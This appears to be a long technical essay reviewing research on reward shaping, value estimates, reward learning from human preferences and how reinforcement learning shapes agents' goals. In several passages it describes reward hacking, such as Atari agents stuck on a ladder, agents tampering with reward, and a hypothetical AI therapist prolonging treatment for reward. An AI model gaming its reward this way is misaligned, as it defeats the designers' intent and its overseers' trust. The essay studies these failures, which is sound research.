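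If a critic's values are the backwards potentials from before (2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C) and λ is 0, stepping right from A again scores −1.1 and bumping into the wall scores −0.2, so until the critic improves, the agent learns to bump. With the same critic and λ at 1, walking straight to G scores −1.19 and bumping once first scores −1.271, so the two are ranked correctly from the start.

Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ in their experiments. They treat γ as an algorithm setting for reducing noise in a task whose true return has no discount. Lowering λ causes bias only while the critic is inaccurate, but lowering γ changes the agent's objective even when the critic is accurate. They consider bias worse than noise because bias can leave an agent with a poor solution even with unlimited data.

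### Advice about actions

A potential that depends only on the state can't show an agent which way to go the first time. The head-start agent on B begins with both Q-values tied at 1. The head start in the original corridor example was stronger because going right began with the larger Q-value.

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended shaping to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. Each Q-value the agent learns is then too low by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. If the potential is 1 for right and 0 for left, the Q-values on B end up at 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for right and 0.729 for left, so an agent that chose the larger would go the wrong way. The agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to each Q-value before choosing.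 With that correction, the method amounts to starting the Q-table at Φ(s, a).

Harutyunyan and colleagues' method for turning any bonus into a potential left this correction out. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, traced the problem to one step of the proof. The method learns a second table, Φ(s, a), from the designer's bonus with its sign reversed, and uses the table's changing entries as the potentials. The shaping rewards from time t onwards sum to −Φₜ(s, a), so the agent should add back the potential at time t. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that it should add back the initial potential, which would mean adding nothing because the table starts at 0. The initial potential is the right correction only for the first action the agent ever takes.

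Once the second table has converged, its entries satisfy Φ(s, a) = −bonus + γΦ(s′, a′) on average, which rearranges to γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = bonus. So the shaping reward that was supposed to be safe is the designer's bonus again, with all its original problems.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a two-by-two grid, with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. The original method never settled on the best policy, even with more exploration, but a corrected version that added back the current potential did. When they switched to good advice, though, the corrected version learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. They attribute this to the potential of an advised action, which good advice keeps making more negative. Suppose the potential was −0.5 when the agent last updated its Q-value, and is now −0.8. The Q-value is too high by 0.5, and adding back −0.8 lowers it by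 0.8, so the advised action looks 0.3 worse than it should.

Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward and learns the advice in a separate table. When it chooses an action, it takes the one with the largest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The minus sign is there because Φ still accumulates the advice with its sign reversed. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so after C episodes the advice has no influence and the agent can find the best policy whenever an unadvised agent can. On the small grid, it found the best policy despite the bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent on the 20 by 20 grid and in the cart-pole task.

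The speed results are less convincing than the guarantee. Behboudian and colleagues tried several values of C and kept the best one for each kind of advice. On the small grid, that was 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose C that way, and bad advice with C at 50 would harm learning for ten times as long. On the two larger tasks, they tested only good advice.

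A similar mismatch between potentials appears in Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, where a language model divides a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress on the current one, and these scores serve as potentials. Hounwanou and colleagues claim that wrong scores can only slow learning, not change where training ends. But their shaping reward uses the same subgoal in both of its terms. When the agent finishes a subgoal, the program adds the new state's potential under that subgoal, then on the next step subtracts the same state's potential under the next subgoal. If a finished subgoal scores 1 and a fresh one scores 0, the agent keeps a bonus of γ for each subgoal it completes, including useless ones. Their numerical check uses a task with three states and no change of subgoal, so it couldn't have revealed this bonus.

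### Heuristics that shorten the horizon

Even perfect potentials may not make learning fast. With the optimal values as potentials, the best action always has the highest immediate reward, but the learning algorithm has no way of knowing that. Its discount factor is the same as before, so it goes on estimating distant consequences. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start from this observation. Their designer supplies a heuristic h, which is a guess at the optimal value of each state, and the agent trains on a changed problem:

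new reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

new discount factor = λγ

The mixing coefficient λ lies between 0 and 1 and is separate from the λ in generalised advantage estimation. The agent faces the original task when λ is 1, while at 0 it looks one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that.

Although the formula changes the reward, it is easier to understand as a change to the value estimate. In the temporal-difference error, the usual term γV(s′) splits into two parts:

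error = r + λγV(s′) + (1 − λ)γh(s′) − V(s)

The agent now predicts future reward by combining its own value estimate with the designer's guess. The guess enters every update while λ is below 1, unlike an initial value, which is set only once.

In the corridor with λ at 0, a heuristic of 0, 1, 2 and 0 makes the agent go right everywhere without having to look more than one step ahead. Moving right from B scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and moving left scores 0. On C, right scores 1 and left scores 0.9. With the backwards heuristic of 2, 1, 0 and 0, bumping into the wall on A scores 1.8 and going right scores 0.9. Staying at the wall remains the best policy for the changed problem until λ reaches about 0.93. The same numbers used as potentials would not have changed the best policy, so Cheng and colleagues give up policy invariance while λ rises in exchange for a shorter horizon.

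Their main theorem splits the agent's shortfall from the best possible return into two parts. The regret comes from solving the changed problem imperfectly, and the bias from the changed problem being the wrong one. A smaller λ makes the regret easier to reduce with limited experience but leaves more room for bias. The bias is 0 if the heuristic equals the optimal values, whatever λ is, and also if λ is 1, whatever the heuristic is. For a heuristic within ε of the optimal values, they show that the bias is at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². With γ at 0.9, that is 100ε for λ at 0 and about 30ε for λ at 0.5. (The bound is loose, since it still gives ε at λ = 1.)

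The differences between a heuristic's values for different states matter more than the overall accuracy of those values. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a row of ten squares where the best policy is always to go right. With λ at 0.5, using a short-sighted policy's value estimates as the heuristic led the agent to the wrong policy. Using a random policy's estimates led it to the right one, even though the random policy earned less from the starting square than the short-sighted one. The random policy's estimates were too low, but they rose and fell in roughly the same places as the optimal values.

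Underestimating a state's value is also safer than overestimating it. The agent collects a share of h(s′) at every step, so it can get stuck in a state whose value is too high, as it did at the wall. Cheng and colleagues prove a smaller upper bound on the bias for "improvable" heuristics, meaning those where the best action's one-step lookahead value in every state is at least as high as the heuristic's value for that state. They recommend pessimistic estimates for this reason.

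In practice, λ starts low and rises during training. Cheng and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robot-control tasks, using the soft actor-critic algorithm and 30 random seeds. The heuristic sped up learning on all five, though only slightly on one running task, and on a swimming task the agent may have settled on a worse solution. Potential-based shaping with the same heuristics did worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues say this is because shaping changes the scale of the rewards, to which soft actor-critic is sensitive, and doesn't shorten the horizon. The comparison was not quite even, because they tuned the algorithm's learning rates and discount factor on the original reward and then tuned the schedule for λ, while shaping ran with settings chosen for the original reward's scale.

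On a hopping task, the best schedule kept λ at about 0.95 almost throughout, and performance fell when λ stayed above 0.98. The guarantee about the end point applies only as λ approaches 1, so the method's speed on this task came from a setting that the guarantee doesn't cover.

### An update rule that moves the end point

TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, changed the value estimate in order to move the end point. (TurnTrout is the username of Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher.) Their concern was mode collapse, in which a policy ends up giving nearly all its probability to one action although others are almost as good. The ordinary error subtracts the value of the state. Theirs, the action-conditioned temporal-difference error, subtracts the Q-value of the action the agent took:

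r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)

In their example, a language model completes the phrase "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or with "party", for a reward of 0.5. All estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 1, and both words start with equal probability. Each error is added to the logit of the chosen word, a score that determines its probability. Suppose the model chooses wedding, party, party, wedding:

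| Choice | Ordinary error | Chance of "wedding" afterwards | Action-conditioned error | Chance of "wedding" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wedding | 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
| party | −0.5 | 82% | 0.5 | 62% |
| party | 0 | 82% | 0 | 62% |
| wedding | 0.5 | 88% | 0 | 62% |

Under the ordinary rule, the value of the state moves between 1 and 0.5. Each switch to "wedding" therefore earns another 0.5, each switch to "party" loses 0.5, and the probability of "wedding" rises towards 1. Under the new rule, every reward soon matches its own prediction and the updates stop. The final logits are the starting logits plus the rewards, which gives a Boltzmann policy over the rewards instead of an optimal policy.

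That end point also depends on the starting estimates. If the Q-value for "party" starts at −1 instead of 0, the first "party" produces an error of 1.5. The final logits are then 1 for "wedding" and 1.5 for "party", so the model permanently prefers the worse word. In Q-learning, a wrong starting value disappears with experience. Here the Q-value also corrects itself, but the logits keep the change that the wrong starting value caused.

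A finite update can still be large. TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn discuss an agent that can eat pizza for a reward of 10 or tamper with its reward signal to get 100. They put the final chance that it eats pizza at 0.02%, but by their own rule the logits differ by 90, which makes the chance less than one in 10³⁹, so the policy has effectively collapsed.

Their experiment used a very small transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, which played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Alternating between cooperation and defection earned the most. With proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, the network learned almost at once to always alternate. With the new error, it mostly alternated at first, then drifted towards a more even mixture. This avoids collapse, but the results varied between trials and with details of the implementation.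 TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn lean towards thinking that the policy was heading for equal probabilities, which would mean it was gradually losing what the reward had taught it. They say this would be disappointing if it held generally. They also hoped to compare the two rules on text adventure games, but their language models couldn't learn to play.

Commenters on *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* disputed the diagnosis. One argued that the constant learning rate causes the swings, and that mode collapse is unrelated to them and comes from too little exploration. The reply was that the new rule converges even with a constant rate, so the swings did cause the collapse in the example. The commenter has the stronger argument, at least on whether collapse requires the swings. If "wedding" has probability p, the exact value of the state is 0.5 + 0.5p, so the exact advantage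 of "wedding" is 0.5(1 − p). This is positive until p reaches 1, so a perfect critic with no swings would also push the policy towards "wedding" every time.

More exploration wouldn't change that either, because "wedding" is the best answer under the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* supports this reading. It argues that maximising expected return itself causes collapse onto a few outcomes, and that weak exploration is an incomplete explanation.

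Other commenters objected that collapse is sometimes desirable. If one action shelves a box for a reward of 0.1 and another injures a coworker for −10, the agent should never choose the injury. An agent that started with equal probabilities and was trained with the new rule would still have about a 1 in 24,000 chance of choosing it at each decision. TurnTrout answered a similar objection by arguing that reward shapes the network's internal decision-making rather than marking what is best, and that an AI can learn to reason correctly without unlimited reinforcement of one line of reasoning. The two-word example can't settle this claim about how goals form.

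A commenter also pointed to earlier work on baselines that depend on the action, such as the Q-Prop algorithm, which used one to reduce noise and added a term to cancel the bias it introduces. The action-conditioned error has no such term, so it changes the end point of training, while an ordinary baseline doesn't. The same commenter preferred the usual remedies, a reward for randomness or a penalty for moving away from the starting policy (a KL penalty), because their optimal policies are easier to analyse. But a KL penalty may not prevent collapse. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the target of such training can itself be collapsed under common settings, such as a weak penalty.

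### Which changes wash out

A change to the value estimates eventually disappears if later updates stop applying it and the agent keeps trying every action. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the estimate for the next state is already right, each visit removes a tenth of the remaining error in a starting Q-value, leaving about 12% after twenty visits. An action that the agent never tries keeps all of its starting error. Explicit shaping and heuristic guidance apply their advice again at every step, so its effect disappears only if its weight reaches 0 while enough training remains.

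The effect of a permanently lower discount factor, or of a λ in heuristic guidance that stops at 0.95, doesn't fade with experience. The algorithm applies the change to every update, so more experience only brings the agent closer to the solution of the changed problem. Potential-based shaping is also permanent, but its terms cancel along any path.

Actor-critic agents need more caution, because the critic can recover from a mistake before the actor does. Suppose the backwards critic has trained the actor to bump into the wall on A 999 times in 1,000. Once the critic is accurate, going right has a positive advantage, but the agent tries it only once in 1,000 decisions. Bumping into the wall is now so close in value to the policy's average that each bump changes the actor very little. With unlimited training the actor would recover, but a training run of ordinary length might well end with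 the agent still at the wall.

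## Proofs about rewarding means as if they were ends

The optimal value of each state is ideal as a potential or a starting estimate, but using it as reward can produce the worst behaviour the task allows. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves this for a small example in which mixing a fraction of the value into the reward is enough.

Terminal goals are things a person wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals are things a person wants as means to something else. Suppose an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, it should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Conflating reward with value means treating an instrumental goal as a terminal one, because a state that leads to good outcomes is rewarded as if reaching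 it were the aim.

Formally, a proxy reward conflates the two if, after multiplying it by some positive number and adding some constant, it satisfies

proxy reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × optimal value

Here β is the degree of conflation, which is above 0 and at most 1. When β is 1, the agent's reward is the value of its current state.

These tasks never end and have no discounting, so Marklund and colleagues compare policies by their average reward per step. The value of a state is then how much more reward the agent will collect from that state onwards than if it earned the long-run average at every step, and only the differences between states matter.

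### A three-state example

The agent moves between a common state with a reward of 0, a middle state with a reward of −1, and a goal state with a large reward M. The middle state is the instrumental goal, and the goal state is the terminal goal. In the common state, the action "move" takes the agent to the middle state with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. In the middle state, "move" always takes it to the goal state. The agent can also choose to stay in either of these two states. From the goal state, it always returns to the common state.

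If M is 20 and ε is 1/15, a round trip takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19. The average is 19/17, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible. The worst possible average is −1, which the agent gets by going to the middle state and staying there.

Suppose the designer gives the middle state a proxy reward of x and leaves the other two rewards correct. Staying in the middle earns x per step and round trips average (20 + x)/17 per step, so the two are equal when x is 1.25. The best policy under the proxy is still the truly best one when x is 1.2, but at 1.3 it becomes staying in the middle forever, and the true average reward per step drops from 1.12 to −1.

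Marklund and colleagues illustrate the trap with a proxy reward of M/20 for the middle state. Here that would be 1, which is too small to create the trap because round trips would earn 21/17, or about 1.24. Their illustration works only if ε is below 1/19.

The optimal values in this example are 0, 16.8 and 18.9, so the middle state is worth nearly as much as the goal. If value makes up 10% of the proxy, the middle state gets a reward of about 0.78 and the best policy doesn't change. The best policy changes at about 12.6%. At 13%, the middle state gets a reward of about 1.31 and the agent stays there.

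### How slight the conflation can be

The main theorem, Theorem 1, is that for any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, the trap appears once M is large enough and ε is small enough. Every policy that is optimal for the proxy then has a true average of −1. Marklund and colleagues prove this by taking ε below β/3 and M above 9/β². For a conflation of 1%, that means an M of more than 90,000, but a much smaller M can be enough. A direct calculation for the example shows that the trap already appears at 1% when M is 200 and ε is 1/400.

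The theorem shows that for a given degree of conflation, some environment is extreme enough for it to do harm. But in any given environment with M above 1, a small enough degree of conflation is harmless. So the theorem establishes that fragile environments exist, but not how common they are.

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment fragile:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
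- Some states offer high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

The example shows why both are needed. If the first move always succeeded, a round trip would take three steps, and the optimal values would be 0, 6.33 and 13.67. Even if those values were the whole reward, the agent would earn 6.67 per step from round trips and only 6.33 from staying in the middle. And if the agent couldn't stay in the middle state, no reward there could make it stay.

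They also describe two hypothetical cases outside the example. In the first, an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might earn reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the therapist earns the most by prompting short abstentions and never building up to a cure. In the second, people want a system to shut down, and its reward is partly for steps towards shutting down. The system could then earn the most reward by taking such steps indefinitely without finishing.

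Marklund and colleagues concede that Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general version to future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a proxy is unlikely to be an exact weighted mix of reward and value. The strictness is a smaller problem than the theorem's narrow scope, because the example doesn't need an exact mix. With the common state at 0, the agent stays in the middle whenever the proxy reward there is positive and more than a sixteenth of the reward at the goal.

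### Rewarding value and rewarding a change in value

Potential-based shaping can use the same optimal values without harm because, without discounting, it rewards only changes in value. The agent receives 16.8 for reaching the middle state, 2.1 for going on to the goal, and −18.9 for returning to the common state, which add up to 0 by the same cancellation as before. The agent gets no shaping reward for staying in the middle, because the value doesn't change.

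The average rewards per step are these:

| Policy | True reward | True reward, but 1.3 in the middle | Value as the reward | True reward plus change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep making round trips | 1.12 | 1.25 | 2.10 | 1.12 |
| Go to the middle and stay | −1 | 1.3 | 16.8 | −1 |

The agent that settles in the middle earns 16.8 in shaping reward on the way there, but only once, so it adds nothing to an average over unlimited time. When the value itself is the reward, the agent earns 16.8 again at every step. That agent is hacking a flawed reward, unlike one that learns to hoard keys when only opening chests earns reward.

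As in the corridor, shaping with the optimal values makes the total reward equal to the optimal advantages, except that here the total is higher by a constant 1.12, the average reward. Each move has an expected advantage of 0, staying in the common state has −1.12, and staying in the middle has −2.12. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that an agent rewarded with the optimal advantages has the same optimal policies as one rewarded with the true reward.

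A program that learns the advantages from data will get them slightly wrong, though, and the cancellation will no longer be exact. Suppose it overestimates both actions in the middle state by 3. Moving on then scores 3 and staying scores 0.88, so an agent that takes the action with the higher score still moves on. But an agent that treats the scores as rewards and maximises their average will stay, because staying earns 0.88 per step and round trips earn only 3/17, or about 0.18.

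Knox and colleagues trace the damage to errors of this kind, where the best action in some state no longer scores exactly 0. The amount of harm depends on whether the agent can find a loop with a high total score. They advise taking the action with the highest learned advantage instead of running reinforcement learning on the advantages.

### How human choices can teach the wrong reward

Designers often learn a reward function from people instead of writing it by hand. In the usual method, people see pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the one they prefer. The program then looks for rewards that would explain the choices, on the assumption that

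chance of choosing clip 1 = σ(total reward in clip 1 − total reward in clip 2)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any difference into a probability. This assumes that people judge a clip by the reward received within it. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, gives a simple case where they probably don't. A robot on a grid should reach a treasure, and neither clip gets that far. Under the assumption, a person would be indifferent between the clips, but a real person would most likely prefer the one in which the robot moves towards the treasure.

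Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people instead add the reward in the clip to their estimate of the future reward from the state where the clip ends. Theorem 2 in the later work combines this model of people with the usual learning rule. It assumes that each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, that a chain of comparisons links all the states, and that there is unlimited data. The learned reward is then the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation.

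In the three-state example, a person compares two clips that start in the middle state, one that steps to the goal and one that stays put. The reward for the starting state is the same in both clips and cancels, leaving only the difference in value, 2.1. The person therefore chooses the goal with probability σ(2.1), or about 89% of the time. To match that 89%, the learning rule sets the goal's reward 2.1 higher than the middle state's, although the true difference is 21.

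By the same reasoning, it learns that the middle state's reward is 16.8 higher than the common state's. To measure that gap exactly, it would need enough data to include cases where a person prefers the common state, which happens about once in 19 million choices. No real dataset is that large, but an exact measurement is hardly necessary. When the goal's reward is 2.1 higher than the middle state's, any gap of more than about 0.14 between the middle state and the common state makes staying optimal.

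A reward learned in this way always produces the worst policy in the three-state example if ε is below 1 and M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²) (Theorem 3). When ε is 1/15, M only has to exceed about 1.08. With longer clips, the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in that case too, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

All this depends on how people choose between clips. Knox and colleagues assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total advantage. If so, the usual learning rule recovers advantages, which are safe to use as rewards if they are exact. They cite earlier work in which this model fitted human choices better than the assumption that people judge by the reward received.

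The two accounts predict the same choices if both clips start in the same state and the outcome of every action is certain, because choosing the step that leads to the better state is then the same as choosing the better step. A reward function that depends only on the state, as in Theorem 2, can explain those choices only as value. One that also depends on the action could explain them as value or as advantage, and comparisons of this kind can't determine which.

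### The agent on the ladder

Marklund and colleagues also give examples of trained agents, some of them from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine video games without access to the score, using rewards learned from comparisons of clips less than two seconds long. They then froze some of the learned reward functions and trained new agents on them from scratch. On three games, *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the learned reward rose while the true score collapsed.

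In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. The new agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, which Marklund and colleagues take as a sign of conflation. The game also has both fragile properties, since the agent can finish the level only once but can stand on the top rung for as long as it likes.

The behaviour fits the theory, but human foresight may not have caused it. Most of the comparisons came from a program that picked whichever clip had the higher true score, without predicting what would happen afterwards. The frozen reward functions came from the best of several runs, which suggests they were trained on the program's labels, because the human-labelled condition had only one run per game. Some runs also included automatic labels that ranked clips of an expert player above clips of an agent that had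 so far only learned to imitate that player. Those labels could have led the reward functions to reward places along the expert's route, including the ladder.

The runs with human labels are better evidence for the mechanism. Ibarz and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. The contractors still favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, which led to "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. Agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than those trained on the program's labels in three games. They did better in one, *Beamrider*, probably because the contractors shaped the reward helpfully.

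Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward function was frozen. If comparisons continued during training, annotators could rate the hacking lower as soon as it became common.

### Learning reward and value separately

Marklund and Van Roy's remedy is to fit two functions to the choices, one for reward and one for the person's estimate of future reward, and to train the agent only on the first. They work out when each learning rule would recover a reward that expresses the person's preferences, given unlimited data:

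| How people choose | Rule assumes reward received | Rule assumes advantage | Rule assumes reward plus expected future reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| By reward received | Yes | No | Yes |
| By advantage | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| By reward plus expected future reward | No | No | Yes |

The beliefs here are about how the environment works. In the last row, the two-function rule succeeds even if the person's beliefs are wrong, because the mistakes end up in the second function.

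Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who wanted the robot to reach the same corner. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, so they put a high value on every corner. The program recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range, whereas Ibarz and colleagues used at most 6,800 for a whole video game.

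Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the person's estimate of the future is then the same for both and cancels out. Such pairs are easy to arrange on a small grid, but much harder where the agent rarely reaches the same state twice.

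## Arguments about how rewards and value estimates form an agent's goals

The proofs about shaping compare policies by their return in a given environment. Predicting what an agent will pursue in a new environment also requires a theory of how training gives it a goal. One theory is that the goal is whatever the reward function ranks highest. Another is that reward only strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action. A third is that an agent that plans pursues whatever its learned value function rates highly. Proponents of these theories say very little about shaping, so most of what follows about shaping is inference from their theories.

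### The goal as what the reward function ranks highest

Reinforcement learning texts usually describe the agent this way. TurnTrout, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), collects examples, including a well-known survey's statement that the agent's job is to find a policy that maximises some long-run measure of reinforcement. Slides from 2026 by de Font Reaulx put it more briefly: in the standard model, reward "teaches and is the target". (The slides propose an alternative in which rewards are only evidence about a hidden quantity, and that quantity is the target.)

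Textbook statements about maximising reward can refer to the target of the training algorithm or the target of the policy it produces, a distinction that AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested in the comments on TurnTrout's essay. Daniel Filan defended the statements there as describing a division of labour, in which the designer writes a reward function that encourages good behaviour and the algorithm looks for a policy that maximises it. This describes the algorithm fairly, but the theory depends on the stronger claim that the trained policy has the same target, even in situations where it was never trained.

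If that claim is true, the predictions about shaping follow from the theorems. Potential-based shaping can't change the goal, because it doesn't change the ranking of policies. Starting value estimates can't change it either, since they aren't part of the reward. A plain bonus can change the goal, though the effect may appear only in a new environment. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 0.1 each time it chooses "right". In the training corridor, that is well below the limit of about 0.27, so walking to G is still the best policy. In a mirror image of the corridor, the agent starts against a wall on its right, with G three steps to its left. Walking to G is worth 0.81, but pushing against the wall forever is worth 1. A potential-based bonus would cancel out in both corridors.

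The agents that ran past the coin are a known counterexample to this theory, since their reward function ranked reaching the coin highest.

### Reward as reinforcement

TurnTrout argues that reward changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations, rather than setting a target. In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. At those moments, the network's computations are about the trash, the can and how to grip things, so the reward strengthens those computations.

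Later, the robot works out that the button causes the reward. TurnTrout argues that it still has no reason to press the button, because training never strengthened a computation aimed at reward. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to do so again, and then less trash would end up in the can.

Some theorems show that certain algorithms converge to the policy with the highest return, which seems to contradict this. TurnTrout answers that the theorems assume far more exploration than any real agent does. If they applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would end up crossing the world to get it, even if they had never tried it.

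He concludes that trained agents won't primarily value reward for its own sake. In 2023 he added that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't plan ahead. He also concludes that, for any algorithm that uses reward to compute updates, a reward function is a schedule of reinforcement rather than a measure of how good each outcome is. He mentions shaping only in a footnote, as the most prominent counterexample to the idea that rewards express what the designer ultimately prefers. For example, a designer who rewards a bicycle agent for riding towards a place doesn't care about the riding for its own sake.

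If reward works this way, even policy-invariant shaping could change the learned goal, because it changes which behaviour the agent repeats early in training. TurnTrout doesn't draw this conclusion, but a small calculation supports it.

Suppose a lamp hangs over G, and a very simple network goes right with probability

σ(d + k × lamp)

"Lamp" is 1 if the lamp hangs over the next square to the right, −1 if it hangs over the next square to the left, and 0 if it is further away. The weight d measures a general tendency to go right, and k measures a tendency to go towards the lamp. Both weights and the critic's estimates start at 0. The first episode happens to go straight from A to G, and the policy-gradient rule then updates the network's weights once, with a learning rate of 2.

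Without shaping, only the last step, from C to G, has an error. The error is 1 and the lamp is in view, so d and k both rise to 1. With the potentials 0, 1, 2 and 0, the errors are 0.9, 0.8 and −1, as before. The weight d changes by the sum of all three errors and rises to 0.7, while k changes only on the last step and falls to −1.

If each agent starts one square to the right of a lamp, which never happens in training, the unshaped agent goes either way with equal probability, but the shaped agent walks away from the lamp 85% of the time.

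More training would probably narrow this gap but might not close it. The network's behaviour in the training corridor depends only on d (on A and B) and d + k (on C), so any weights that make both large will do well there. The updates also shrink as the agent becomes surer of going right. TurnTrout makes a similar point about agents in general. An agent that already grabs every lollipop it sees out of habit gets little further training from lollipops, so the habit can keep other motives that would have produced the same action from developing.

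By Wiewiora's equivalence, starting the critic's estimates at the potentials gives the same three errors and therefore the same weights. So if early reinforcement forms goals, moving a hint from the reward to the value estimates doesn't protect the goal, because the errors reinforce the same actions either way.

The exception is an agent that has no critic and credits every action with the whole episode's return. Shaping adds nothing to that return when the agent starts on A, so it makes no early difference that could change the goal.

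A plain bonus strengthens the behaviour it rewards. By this reasoning, a bonus too small to change the optimal policy could still create a habit that persists after the bonus is removed. A bonus large enough to make an endless loop optimal might do no harm if the agent never finds the loop.

### Whether training favours agents that seek reward

TurnTrout's first conclusion drew many objections. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the comments on the essay that if an agent understands the world well, "do what I expect to lead to reward" will tend to get more reward than "try to complete the task". Gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights, should therefore favour the first policy over time.

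The essay responds to such arguments by claiming that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always comes with it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their overriding aim.

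Christiano replied that this works only if reward and task completion coincide perfectly, which he called an extremely strong condition. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, gave the example of an AI trained on human ratings, which could almost always do slightly better by considering what the rater will reward. Christiano also thought people were weak evidence, because a lot goes on in a brain besides searching for high reward.

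His point about coincidence seems right, and it is relevant to shaping. Training selects equally for reward and task completion only while the two coincide, and where they differ, it favours reward. A plain bonus makes them differ at every step. Potential-based shaping also makes them differ at individual steps, but the totals still rank policies in the same order.

Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agreed with most of the essay but wanted narrower wording. He would say that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximise reward, and would limit the claim to a particular class of planning agents. He pointed out that other pressures in training can favour a policy that earns slightly less reward. An agent that already wants to complete the task and understands its situation may also avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Filan doubted that this would hold for long, because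 training in a complicated environment rewards trying new things.

Another argument is that training favours compact goals. If an agent trains on both mazes and sonnets, the single aim of getting reward is useful in every task, while a habit specific to mazes is useful only in mazes. TurnTrout raises this possibility and replies that such training selects equally hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. His reply shows that several goals fit the training, but the argument depends on which of them a network learns most easily, and the reply doesn't settle that.

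An agent's critic is trained to predict reward, so the agent might need only a small change to start pursuing reward. Matthew Gray argued that if a network has any internal setting for how much it cares about reward, training will turn that setting up. TurnTrout replied that an agent can predict reward without wanting it, just as he can roughly predict his own brain's reward signals without making them his aim. He also doubted that a new network would contain such a setting, or that training would still turn it up once simpler habits were earning the reward.

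TurnTrout has since softened his position. In 2022, he answered the question of why a young agent wouldn't think about reward by asking why it wouldn't think about the colour of the walls. In 2025, he added that he hadn't understood how pretraining, in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, would make thoughts about reward available from the start. He now says that training on human ratings may well reinforce those thoughts, and that the question is empirical. Olli Järviniemi, who had reviewed TurnTrout's essay favourably, later clarified that reward-seeking is compatible with the essay's main point and that he considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely.

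The claim that has held up best is that training an agent on reward doesn't, by definition, make reward its goal. The stronger claim, that reward won't become the agent's primary goal, depends on what the network can already represent when reinforcement learning begins. If an agent does seek reward, predictions based on how the reward function ranks policies apply again, unless the agent can tamper with the reward signal. Potential-based shaping doesn't protect against tampering, because the agent then sets its own reward.

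### The goal as what the value function rates highly

In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes describes an agent with a learned model of the world, a planner that proposes plans, and a value function that rates them. The reward function trains the value function but does not rate plans itself. In his account, the agent's goals are therefore whatever its value function currently rates highly.

The reward function and the value function take different inputs. A reward function might only check whether someone is pressing a button. The value function rates concepts in the agent's model of the world, so it can rate ideas that no reward function could measure, such as the idea that the universe is infinite. Conversely, an agent can't plan to bring about a rewarding pattern that it has never conceived of.

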